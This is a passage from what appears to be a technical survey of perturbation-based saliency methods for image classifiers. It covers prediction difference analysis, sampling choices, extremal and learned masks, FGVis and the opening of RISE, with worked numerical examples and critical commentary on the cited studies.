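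Patch size had a large effect. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing a single pixel measurably changed AlexNet's prediction. But the signs of single-pixel effects were hard to interpret, and very large patches blurred the map, so they settled on 10×10 patches. In the 2016 version, the most relevant single pixels traced the outlines of objects. Pixels there are the hardest to predict from their neighbours, so this pattern may come from the sampling method as much as from the network.

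The three networks gave different maps for the same image. For a photograph of a balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky, while VGG gave the basket far more importance than anything else. VGG's second-highest prediction was "parachute", and Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that it had learned to tell balloons from parachutes by the square basket. They could have tested this by editing the basket out of balloon photographs, but they don't report doing so.

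Nearly all this evidence is visual. Zintgraf and colleagues chose the main examples from a small set of images, which they call fairly representative, and added maps for 34 random ImageNet photographs alongside gradient maps. They report no deletion metric, localization error or other score over many images. Conditional sampling visibly gives tidier maps, but this evidence does not show whether those maps describe the classifier more accurately.

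### Brain scans of HIV patients

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to MRI scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people, which measured a property of brain tissue that is sensitive to microscopic damage. The classifier was a logistic regression, not a deep network. It used 12 slices of each scan and 70 people from each group, and was 69.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. With patches of 3×3×3 voxels inside cubes of 7×7×7, analysing one scan took about half an hour on an ordinary processor. Zintgraf and colleagues claim no medical validity for the results.

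They compared their maps with a plot of the regression weights, a common display in neuroscience, and found the weights noisier and the same for every patient. The second point is a real advantage of their method. The first is weaker, because a logistic regression is simple enough to check by hand. Its log odds are a weighted sum of the voxel values, so for a single fill the weight of evidence of a patch is

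WE = Σ weight(i) · (x(i) − r(i)) / ln 2

with the sum running over the 27 voxels in the patch. Each voxel in the map then receives the average over the 27 patches that contain it, and these patches reach across a cube of 5×5×5 = 125 voxels. The averaging would smooth the map even if the classifier really did rely on scattered voxels.

### The cost of ten samples

A 10×10 patch has (224 − 10 + 1)² = 215² = 46,225 positions in a 224×224 image. With 10 samples at each position, one map takes 462,250 forward passes, ten times as many as a grey square of the same size needs. Zintgraf and colleagues report average times of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG on a graphics processor. These times, which include drawing the samples, work out to about 385, 257 and 110 passes per second.

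They saw no significant difference with more than 10 samples. Ten samples are few for estimating an average, but a pixel away from the edges lies in 100 patches, so its final value comes from 1,000 altered images. The 2016 version used 20 samples and took half an hour, one hour and five hours for the same three networks.

### Two identical pixels

Conditional sampling avoids strange images, but it can also hide a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose two pixels are always identical in real photographs, both white in half of them and both black in the other half. A classifier reads only pixel 1, and its output is 0.9 for white and 0.1 for black. In the image under explanation, both pixels are white. The table gives the fall in the output for three kinds of fill, with black in the role of the grey square:

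| Fill | Remove pixel 1 | Remove pixel 2 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always black | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The two pixels match in every photograph, so when pixel 1 is missing, conditional sampling uses pixel 2 to fill it with white. This restores the original image, and the only pixel the classifier uses gets no importance. Filling pixel 1 with black gives it its full effect of 0.8, but creates an impossible image in which the pixels differ. Marginal sampling uses that image for half of its samples.

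The impossible image is out of distribution, so another classifier could give the same outputs on every real photograph and still output 0.99 whenever the pixels differ. Filling pixel 1 with black would then give it an importance of −0.09, which would count it as evidence against the class.

However, conditional sampling can't distinguish the original classifier from one that uses only pixel 2. The two classifiers give the same output on every real photograph, so their conditional heatmaps are the same. Marginal sampling instead assigns the 0.4 to whichever pixel the classifier uses.

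Researchers have debated this choice mostly for Shapley values, where they call marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational". In *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend marginal sampling on causal grounds. They argue that an explanation of a model concerns what happens when someone sets its inputs, so correlations between features in the outside world shouldn't affect it. They object that conditional sampling can give credit to features that the model ignores. In the example above, knowing either pixel alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other then adds nothing, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.2, although the classifier never reads pixel 2.

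Frye and colleagues defend conditional sampling in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020). They argue that marginal sampling tests a model on inputs that don't occur and can hide the model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. If pixel 2 were a person's ethnicity and pixel 1 a postcode that revealed it, marginal sampling would give ethnicity no importance. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) makes the first objection for tabular data, where averaging over a column without regard to the others can use combinations of values that never occur.

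Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know which inputs the model uses, which favours marginal sampling. Conditional sampling is favoured when the question is about the data, as when a biologist wants to know which genes carry information about a disease.

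By that reasoning, a heatmap meant to show what an image classifier relies on should be true to the model. But marginal sampling works less well for this on photographs than on tabular data, because a patch pasted in from another picture may have its own effect on the classifier's output.

Prediction difference analysis avoids the objection of Janzing and colleagues because it removes one patch at a time. If the classifier ignores a patch, no fill changes the output and the patch scores zero. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, observe that the scores of perfectly correlated features tend to zero, whereas Shapley values share the importance equally between them. They count this in favour of prediction difference analysis, since any importance it finds must come from the model. However, it also means that a low score doesn't show that the classifier ignores the patch.

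With the Gaussian model this drawback is probably small, because a two-pixel border predicts little beyond colour. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to give predictable pixels even less weight. If a neural inpainter could redraw a dog's ear from the rest of the dog, the ear would receive almost no importance, even if the classifier relied on it.

### Saturated classifiers

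Sampling also does nothing about redundant evidence, such as the two dogs or two wheels in the earlier examples. Deng and colleagues proved that their formula for occlusion scores also holds for the prediction difference, averaged over the fills, so the method still counts interactions repeatedly.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, call a classifier saturated when redundant evidence keeps its output unchanged after a feature is removed. In their example, a classifier takes three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs the largest. For the input (1, 1, 0) the output is 1, and removing any one feature leaves it at 1, so all three get zero importance.

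They tested five networks on a photograph of two zebras and removed a head or part of a body. The probability of "zebra" never changed by more than 0.0095, and in several cases it rose slightly. The changes look this small partly because they used raw probabilities. Removing the head lowered VGG16's probability from 0.9999 to 0.9995, which is a drop of about 2.3 bits in weight of evidence, although the correction for extreme probabilities would reduce that to about 0.5. They repeated the test on the class scores before the softmax, and the saturation remained for Inception-v3 and ResNet.

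Their contextual version reverses the experiment by keeping one patch and removing everything else. With f(j) for the output when only patch j remains, the relevance of everything outside the patch is f(x) − f(j). They divide this equally among the other n − 1 patches, so patch i receives

r(i) = Σ [f(x) − f(j)] / (n − 1), for all j ≠ i

For the input (1, 1, 0), Gu and Tresp take the output for a single feature to be its own value, so f(j) is 1, 1 and 0. The formula then correctly gives 0.5 to each of the first two features and 0 to the third. The sum of f(j) over all patches is the same for every i, so r(i) equals a constant plus f(i)/(n − 1). The heatmap therefore ranks patches by how strongly the classifier recognises the class from each one alone. It does not show evidence spread over several patches when none of them is recognisable by itself.

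In practice, Gu and Tresp cut out the patch, enlarge it to the full input size and classify the crop, so they don't have to fill in any missing pixels. The method depends on the classifier recognising parts of objects at unusual sizes and positions, and they call it unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

To compare methods, Gu and Tresp covered the most important point of each heatmap with a 9×9 patch of constant colour and measured the fall in log odds, averaged over 1,000 images. The contextual method did better than both LIME and the original analysis. It was also faster, taking 43 seconds on VGG16 where the original took 87 minutes. Much of that speedup came from moving the patch in steps of 5 pixels, not from using context. The larger steps divide the number of positions by 25, and the original method could use them too.

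According to Gu and Tresp, other researchers reduced the computation by removing superpixels instead of square patches. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applied the prediction difference to regions at several scales.

### Interactions between patches

To account for interactions, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, based each feature's contribution on game theory and used random sampling to keep the cost down. Blücher and colleagues kept the prediction difference and added a separate term for each interaction. For two regions Y and Z, they split the effect of removing both:

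effect(Y and Z) = main(Y) + main(Z) + joint(Y, Z)

The main effect is the usual score for removing one region while the other stays in place, and the joint effect is whatever remains. For example, the OR of two binary inputs equals 1 if either input is 1. If all four combinations are equally common and the input is (1, 1), removing either one alone changes nothing, so both main effects are 0. Removing both lowers the output from 1 to its average of 3/4, so the joint effect is 1/4, which the single scores miss.

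They also define "shielded" effects, which measure the effect of one region after the other has been removed. With the second input unknown, a first input of 1 still guarantees an output of 1, compared with the average of 3/4. Each shielded main effect is therefore 1/4, and the shielded joint effect is −1/4 because the two inputs supply the same evidence. Both splits add up to 1/4, but the shielded one makes the redundancy easier to recognise.

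For classifiers, Blücher and colleagues replace log odds with the logarithm of the probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 then counts as log2(1.5), or 0.58 bits, instead of the 2.6 bits given by log odds. They chose this measure because of how they define a classifier in which two regions don't interact. Under that definition, only the log probability gives the two regions a joint effect of zero, provided that their fills are independent. They assume that the outputs are real probabilities, so they first calibrate the network by rescaling all its class scores by one factor.

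One test of the method used handwritten digits divided into about 50 superpixels, with fills from a small generative network. For the digit 5, the open white gap had the highest score and interacted most strongly with the corner that encloses it. The scores settled within about 50 classifier runs per superpixel, while sampled Shapley values were still noisy after 600. In five bird photographs, the strongest interactions were between superpixels that also had high individual scores.

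In the bird experiment, Blücher and colleagues used a much cruder method, filling each superpixel with a single colour drawn at random from the colours in the photograph. They class this as conditional because it depends on the image, but it still produces a flat patch like the grey square. They left a systematic comparison of fills on large images to future work.

*Auditing Sybil* (2026), a study of a network that predicts lung cancer risk, also measures interactions between pairs of features. It uses generative inpainting, but defines the value of a set of features by marginal sampling, drawing everything outside the set from the data. Its scores extend Shapley values and give the best least-squares fit to the model's outputs using single features and pairs. They therefore describe the model's average behaviour over many combinations of missing features, whereas the main effects in PredDiff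 describe what happens when one region is removed from an otherwise complete image.

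## Learned blur masks: meaningful and extremal perturbations

A mask that covers two similar dogs at once can reveal the redundant evidence that a sliding patch misses, but there are too many possible masks to test them all. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) treated the choice of mask as an optimization problem. They adjust one mask step by step until it removes as little of the image as possible while still sharply lowering the predicted class's score.

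### Three fills and two objectives

Fong and Vedaldi tried three fills: an average colour, random noise drawn separately for each pixel, and a blurred copy of the image. The first two follow the usual masking formula. With blur, the mask value sets the strength of the effect instead. A pixel with m = 0 gets a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and one with m = 0.5 gets a blur of 5 pixels, which is not the same as an even mixture of the sharp and blurred images. (The printed formula has m where it needs 1 − m and would blur the kept pixels. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, gives it the right way round.)

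With p(x') for the target-class probability of the masked image, the deletion and preservation objectives are

deletion: minimise λ·Σ (1 − m(u)) + p(x')

preservation: minimise λ·Σ m(u) − p(x')

where the sums run over all pixels u. The number λ is a price per pixel. In the deletion objective, removing a pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than λ.

Each step of the search runs the classifier on the current masked image, calculates how the total would change with each mask value, and adjusts all the values slightly to lower it. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, but here the network stays fixed and only the mask changes. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps, each with one forward pass and one backward pass to get the gradients. This takes much less computation than a finely stepped sliding patch, but it requires the classifier's gradients,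 while a sliding patch requires only the classifier's outputs.

### Swirls on a cup

The search also finds masks that lower the probability without removing anything important. Fong and Vedaldi show two examples from photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly. In one, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and GoogLeNet no longer classified the photograph correctly. In the other, the mask should have deleted a pole but added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky instead.

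These masks work like adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Such small changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. As an invented example, suppose that blending any one pixel 2% of the way towards the fill raises the dog score by 0.0002 for half of the image's 50,176 pixels and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. Blending every pixel would leave the score unchanged, but blending only the 25,088 pixels that lower it would reduce it by about 5. Under the area penalty, this is equivalent to removing only 1% of the image. The dog is still plainly visible, and the mask gives no information about where it is.

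Constant colour and noise caused more of these artifacts than blur did, because they can create sharp colour contrasts. The cup's swirls appeared even with all three fills applied together, but Fong and Vedaldi had used penalties ten times weaker than usual for that image. The marks in the sky appeared with a constant fill and the usual penalties, so those penalties were not enough to prevent artifacts by themselves.

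### Low resolution, smoothness and jitter

Fong and Vedaldi's final method makes such patterns harder to form in three ways. The complete loss for deletion is

λ₁·Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂·Σ |∇m(u)|^β + average of p(x') over small random shifts

where ∇m(u) is the difference between neighbouring mask values. The usual settings are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, with blur as the fill.

The mask has only 28×28 = 784 values. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge it eightfold in each dimension to match the image and blur it by 5 pixels, so each value controls a soft-edged block instead of a single pixel. In the calculation above, if pixels with upward and downward effects are randomly mixed, most of those effects cancel within each 64-pixel block. A 2% blend of only the blocks with a net downward effect would then lower the score by about 0.5 instead of 5.

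The second term, the total variation penalty, penalises gradual edges less than sharp ones because its exponent β is 3. A drop from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring values adds 1³ = 1 to the sum, while the same drop in four steps of 0.25 adds only 4·0.25³ = 0.0625. A fine pattern that alternates between high and low values incurs the full penalty for a sharp edge at every change.

Jitter shifts the image and the mask relative to each other by 0 to 3 pixels at each step. This favors masks that work at every shift, such as one that covers a dog's head, over masks that depend on exact alignment with the pixels.

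The starting point also affects the result. The search begins with a blurred disc in the centre of the image, just large enough to cause 99% of the drop in probability that blurring the whole image would. This probably helps when there are two dogs, because slightly blurring either one in the original photograph changes the output very little, so the gradients give the search little direction. When the evidence is already blurred, the search can restore whatever does not need to be removed. But the disc could also bias the result towards the centre of the image.

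### Spoons, bumpers and eyes

Anyone can easily check a mask by blurring the same region by hand and running the classifier again. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object separately, blurring the spoon lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar. They looked through some of ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" pictures and found that spoons seemed to be more common in them than jars. The network had apparently learned to associate the label with the spoon.

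They used the same check to compare two heatmaps of a truck. Contrastive excitation backprop, a version of Zhang and colleagues' method that subtracts the evidence for other classes, highlighted the back bumper. Covering the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

To test whether the masks depended on blur, Fong and Vedaldi turned them into hard-edged regions and applied these to 5,000 images with each of the three fills. The target-class probability fell quickly with all three. This is good evidence that the masks did not rely on fine-tuned artifacts, which would stop working once both the shape and the fill changed.

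The masks also suggested that animals' faces matter more to the network than their feet. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 3,558 images from 76 animal classes in which people had marked the visible eyes and feet. They averaged the mask values in a 5×5-pixel window around each mark. The average was lower around the eyes in all 76 classes, meaning that the mask removed more there. The average at the feet was 3.82 times the average at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

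The consistency across classes is impressive, but it supports a claim about faces better than one about eyes, because each mask value controls an 8×8 block and can't separate an eye from the muzzle beside it. The central starting disc may also have contributed to the result, since feet are often near the bottom of a photograph. Starting some searches from a disc lower in the image would have tested this.

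### A grey square points better

Fong and Vedaldi also measured how well the masks locate objects. They did not expect especially good results, because a mask that finds the smallest decisive part should often leave out most of the object. They measured localization error on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three ways of choosing the threshold for the box, so the results below are given as ranges. For the pointing game they used about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that usually contain several labelled objects. An image counts as difficult if the target category covers less than a quarter of it and at least one other category is present.

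| Method | Localization error (%) | Pointing, all images (%) | Pointing, difficult images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | – | 27.93 | 17.86 |
| Gradient | 41.7–46.0 | 36.40 | 28.21 |
| Learned mask | 43.1–44.0 | 37.49 | 30.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.5–48.1 | 41.10 | 30.59 |
| Blurred circle of variable size | – | 42.31 | 33.87 |
| Grey square | 48.6–51.2 | 44.50 | 36.45 |
| Soft-edged blurred circle | – | 45.41 | 37.45 |
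| Contrastive excitation backprop | 57.0 | 50.95 | 41.99 |

The learned mask is 5 to 7 points better than the grey square at localization, but neither result is strong. Dabkowski and Gal found that a box in the centre of the image, covering half its area, has an error of 46.3%. The grey square is worse than that, and the learned mask is only about 3 points better. (A box around the whole image fails 59.7% of the time here, far more often than on Agarwal and Nguyen's sample.)

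The order reverses in the pointing game, where the plain grey square beats the learned mask by 7 points on all images and by almost 6 on difficult ones. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method did not highlight very small objects, and they blame the area and smoothness penalties, the same constraints that prevent swirls on a cup. Another likely cause is that the pointing game needs a single highest point, which a mask lacks when it removes a whole region evenly.

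The soft-edged circle is the most direct test here of whether softening helps ordinary occlusion. It is 35 pixels wide, has an edge softened by a Gaussian of 10 pixels, and is filled with a 10-pixel blur. It scores 0.91 points more than the grey square on all images and 1.00 more on difficult ones. This small gain may not be due entirely to softness, because the shape and the fill changed too. A grey circle with a soft edge would have separated these effects.

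Fong and Vedaldi conclude that blur is a sound choice even if their optimization does poorly at pointing. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Fong and Vedaldi also use the variable-size circle method to defend the principle of finding the smallest effective mask. They took the 10% of circles that lowered the score most and pointed at the centre of the smallest. This method beat the learned mask but did worse than the fixed-size circle, so choosing the smallest circle did not help with pointing.

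### Why the penalties were a problem

The 2017 loss adds a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the trade-offs between them, and nothing about the classifier determines what those weights should be. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, say that different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them.

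Suppose that keeping 5% of an image gives a probability of 0.6 and keeping 20% gives 0.9. The search maximises this probability minus a penalty proportional to the area kept. If the penalty for keeping the entire image is 1, the scores are 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and 0.9 − 0.20 = 0.70, so the search selects the larger region. If the penalty is 3, the scores are 0.45 and 0.30, so it selects the smaller one. Changing the penalty can therefore change the highlighted area fourfold for the same classifier and photograph.

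Fong and colleagues instead fix the area in advance and search for the region of that size that gives the highest score. They call the result an extremal perturbation. Since all the candidate regions are smooth and have the same area, they only need to maximise the score.

### Fixing the area and the smoothness

It is hard to optimize a count of the mask values equal to 1 with gradient descent, so Fong and colleagues sort the values and compare them with a target list. If the mask should keep a fraction a of N pixels, the target is (1 − a)·N zeros followed by a·N ones. The penalty is the sum of squared differences between the sorted values and the target.

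For example, a mask that should keep two of five pixels might have the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0, 0.2), which become (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) after sorting. Its penalty is the sum of squared differences from (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which is 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.15. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the right total but a penalty of 1.20. The penalty thus enforces the area and pushes every value towards 0 or 1, which largely prevents the faint patterns in the earlier calculation.

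The penalty still has a weight, but the weight no longer sets a trade-off. Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during the search, so that the mask has to meet the area requirement almost exactly. Once the weight is large enough to ensure this, its exact value has little effect on the mask.

They build smoothness into the mask in a similar way. Ordinary blurring would replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, which turns a lone 1 among zeros into something much smaller. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the values (0, 1, 0) become (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and no pixel is fully kept. Fong and colleagues take the largest weighted neighbour instead of the average:

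m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

m̄ is the mask before smoothing, and k is a small disc, equal to 1 at its centre and fading at its edge. With k equal to 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the mask values (0, 1, 0) become (0.5, 1, 0.5). A 1 stays a 1, and the mask provably never changes more steeply than the disc does. Every mask in the search is therefore smooth, without any penalty for roughness. In practice the method uses a softened maximum, because with a true one only the neighbour that gives the maximum would receive a gradient.

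### Sweeping the area

For each image, Fong and colleagues find separate masks that keep 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels and blur the rest. They choose the smallest area at which the pre-softmax class score is at least as high as for the untouched image. Each mask takes 1,600 steps, so all six take 9,600, 32 times as many as the 2017 method.

In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph. Removing the best 20% lowered the score about as far as blurring everything. For other photographs, the 5% masks show the parts most distinctive to the network, such as an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard, and the larger masks add more of the object.

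According to Fong and colleagues, a single extremal mask describes a whole family of perturbations, since no smaller mask reaches the same score. That is true by definition, but in practice the search tests only six areas, considers only smooth masks and may miss the best one. The claim also depends on the fill, because blurred objects can remain recognisable, and the kept region then only has to supply what the blur removed.

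They also tested whether a larger mask always scores at least as high as a smaller one. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and they conclude that networks mostly add up evidence steadily as more of an object appears. However, they compared only masks smaller than the chosen area. If they used the six standard areas, an image with a chosen area of 10% has only one smaller mask and passes automatically because there is nothing to compare, which makes the 98.45% weaker evidence than it seems.

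The pointing game requires a heatmap with a highest point, but their masks were nearly binary, so they added the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum. The second dataset in the table, PASCAL VOC, contains photographs with labelled objects from 20 categories.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
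| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations rank first in only one of the four columns, but they are competitive in all of them, unlike the 2017 masks. Some of the improvement may come from adding four masks together, because the sum peaks where they overlap. Fong and colleagues also used smaller areas for COCO because its objects are smaller. A user who doesn't know the objects' size would have to guess which areas to use.

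Grad-CAM locates objects about as well and needs only one forward and one backward pass. The stronger argument for extremal perturbations is therefore that their result has a clear meaning, namely that a given fraction of the image, with the rest blurred, is enough to reach a given score.

Fong and colleagues also applied this search inside a network, setting some of the 528 feature maps in a middle layer of GoogLeNet to zero and keeping the rest. In one example, keeping 25 maps was enough to reach the original class score. Zero is a less arbitrary fill for a feature map than for a photograph, because a feature map often contains zeros when its pattern is absent.

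### Predicting the mask in one pass

All these methods run a new search for every image. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network to produce the mask directly, which it does for more than 100 images per second. They argue that this also gives better masks, because a network that has to work for thousands of images can't easily fit the peculiarities of each one, as a search on a single image can.

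Their loss combines both objectives. With M for the mask and p for the target-class probability, it is

λ₁·(total variation of M) + λ₂·(average of M) − log p(region kept) + λ₃·p(region removed)^λ₄

They set the exponent λ₄ to 0.3, which keeps the last term important even at low probabilities. When the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, a linear term would fall by only 0.009, but this one falls from 0.251 to 0.126 before multiplication by λ₃ = 5.

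The fill changes at random during training. Half of the time it is a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise. The masking network therefore can't adapt to a single fill, and Dabkowski and Gal report that this greatly improved the masks. Randomising the fill is a simple way to choose what replaces the removed pixels, since a region has to matter under many fills to be included in the mask.

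A masking network can also achieve a low loss by always outlining the most prominent object, whatever the target class. To prevent this, Dabkowski and Gal gave it a false label 30% of the time. In those cases they applied only the penalty on mask size, which is lowest for an empty mask. In their examples, the trained network returns an empty mask when the target class is Irish setter and the picture doesn't contain one.

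They trained one masking network for each classifier, using 250,000 ImageNet photographs. The localization error was 39.8% for AlexNet, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50. The 2017 masks had an error of 43.1% on GoogLeNet, and a VGG network trained with labelled boxes had an error of 34.3%. On their own saliency metric, where lower is better, the masking network for GoogLeNet scored 0.318, close to the score of 0.284 for boxes drawn by people.

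These results show that the network outlines objects well, but they don't establish what the classifier relies on. A conference reviewer of Dabkowski and Gal's paper similarly objected that both tests measure saliency only indirectly. The masking network is built on a ResNet-50 that can already recognise ImageNet objects, so some of the neat outlines may reflect its knowledge rather than the classifier's. However, the classifier does influence the masks, since those for AlexNet were larger than those for the other two classifiers. A masking network without pretraining also produced clear masks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network may have its own biases.

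### FGVis: blocking new evidence

Low-resolution masks can't show fine detail such as the wires of a fence or tiny bleeding points in a retina. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) introduced FGVis, which learns a separate mask value for every pixel and colour channel. This removes the usual protection against adversarial patterns, so FGVis adds a different one when computing the gradients.

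Under their rule, a unit inside the network may respond to the masked image no more strongly than it did to the original. If an edge-detecting unit had an activation of 2.0 at some point in the original, the masked image may reduce it but not increase it. Whenever the activation goes outside 0 to 2.0, FGVis sets the gradient through that unit to zero, so the search has no gradient to push it further. The search can no longer use swirls on a cup, because they would activate units that were inactive in the original.

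To test this, Wagner and colleagues searched 1,000 ImageNet photographs for evidence of a class that was not there, usually the one with the lowest predicted probability. Without the defence, the search succeeded every time on all four networks. It turned a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, into an image that VGG16 classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the defence, it succeeded for two images on VGG16 and for none on AlexNet, ResNet-50 or GoogLeNet. These results are much stronger evidence than the visual examples of 2017.

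FGVis uses a plain grey fill, which can create edges and textures that were not in the photograph. The defence stops the search from exploiting them, but they still affect the classifier's output, because Wagner and colleagues leave the forward pass unchanged.

Separate mask values for each colour channel showed that VGG16 relied on yellow for school buses but mostly on edges for minivans. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of whole photographs, which doesn't require filling in any pixels. Of the 42 correctly classified school buses, 8.3% kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans.

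On the deletion metric, FGVis scored 0.0644 for ResNet-50 and 0.0636 for VGG16, compared with 0.1076 and 0.0980 for RISE, the best of the other methods. Wagner and colleagues attribute the gap to finer detail. But FGVis should do well on this metric because it finds its mask by deleting pixels to lower the probability, which is nearly what the metric measures. The act of removing thousands of scattered pixels may also disturb the classifier.

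### Learning the fill as well

Enguehard made the fill part of the optimization, working with time series instead of images. His example is a signal with regular spikes, where one spike adds no new information. Replacing it with an average or a blur leaves a gap in the pattern, which can change the model's output and make the spike look important. Another spike would be a better fill, so he trained a small network to produce the fill, optimizing it together with the mask.

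A learned fill could copy the original input, which would preserve the output even if the mask removed everything. To prevent this, Enguehard added a penalty that keeps the fill close to zero unless a different value helps. On artificial data where he knew which values mattered, the method had an average precision of 0.885 and an average recall of 0.781, compared with 0.711 and 0.763 for an earlier method with a fixed fill. The learned fill may not explain the entire gain, because he also dropped the fixed mask area, which he thought took a lot of computation to tune.

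Some later researchers kept the fixed classifier and learned mask but took their fills from a generative network. Others still adjust the mask or use simple fills. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) adds a term that requires the prediction to hold against random backgrounds, much like the random fills of Dabkowski and Gal. *SSplain* (2025) multiplies the image by the mask, which amounts to a black fill, and treats sparsity and smoothness as constraints instead of penalties. It is used to find blood vessels that reveal retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) changes the objective and the penalties to get more detailed masks, and extends the method to text.

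### Contours, budgets and several answers

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, restrict the mask to the inside of a single smooth outline. A centre point and a short sum of waves define the outline, with the sum giving its distance from the centre in each direction. With K waves, this takes 2K + 3 numbers, far fewer than the 784 of the 2017 mask. The mask can't form scattered marks, even if they would lower the loss.

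They compared it with the 2019 method on 100 ImageNet photographs, measuring the share of the heatmap that falls on the labelled object. For ResNet-50, the outline scored 0.779 and the 2019 mask 0.806. For DINO, a network trained without labels, the outline scored higher, at 0.814 against 0.758. A second measure tested whether the highlighted regions affect the output, with higher scores being better. On ResNet-50, the outline scored 0.050 and the 2019 mask 0.091. So the stricter shape doesn't always give a better explanation. The outline also fits long, thin objects poorly, and covering two separate objects takes two outlines.

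In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) optimize the area along with the mask. Their method, SEAMS, learns a budget α for the average mask value. The loss includes 2·α and the squared difference between the outputs for the original and masked images. This reintroduces the kind of trade-off that Fong and colleagues tried to remove, because the weight of 2 now determines the region's size.

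SEAMS fills removed pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a distractor, a copy strongly distorted in shape and colour. The blur retains the general layout, while the distractor makes it harder for the classifier to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring. Both come from the image itself, so the method needs no other pictures. However, the budget α also sets the mixture, because a fully removed pixel gets a share α of the distractor and 1 − α of the blur. When α falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the blur's share rises from 75% to 95%. A smaller budget therefore leaves fewer original pixels but also makes the fill easier by reducing the distractor, which may be part of the reason some masks look sufficient.

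Fong and colleagues search for a mask separately at each area, so the 10% mask may cover a different part of the image from the 5% mask. To address this, Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, train a small network for each photograph that takes a pixel's position and the desired area and returns the mask value. One network covers all areas from 2.5 to 20%, and its masks grow more continuously.

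Training the mask-generating network several times from different random weights gave, for some photographs, plausible masks that did not overlap at all. A further search for such alternatives added a penalty for overlap with the masks already found. Some of the new masks covered the object, and others covered surroundings that usually accompany it. Either region was enough for the classifier, so a single learned mask can identify a sufficient region without showing that the classifier needs it.

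## Averaging over random soft masks: RISE

In RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), Petsiuk and colleagues generate thousands of random masks, each covering many parts of the image at once, and run the classifier on each masked image. They then average the masks, giving more weight to those that left the target class with a high probability. Unlike learned masks, this method needs no gradients or search. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial system that a researcher can query but not inspect.

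### A pixel's average score

Let M be a random mask, for now containing only zeros and ones, and f(x·M) the target-class probability of the masked image. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel u as the expected probability over all masks that keep it:

S(u) = E[f(x·M) | M(u) = 1]

This expectation is a sum over every possible mask m, weighted by the mask's probability given that u stays. That probability is P(m)/P(M(u) = 1) if m keeps u, and zero if it doesn't. Multiplying by m(u), which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, covers both:

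S(u) = [1 / P(M(u) = 1)] · Σ f(x·m) · m(u) · P(m)

The sum has far too many terms to calculate, so RISE draws N masks at random and estimates it. With p for the probability of keeping a pixel, the estimate is

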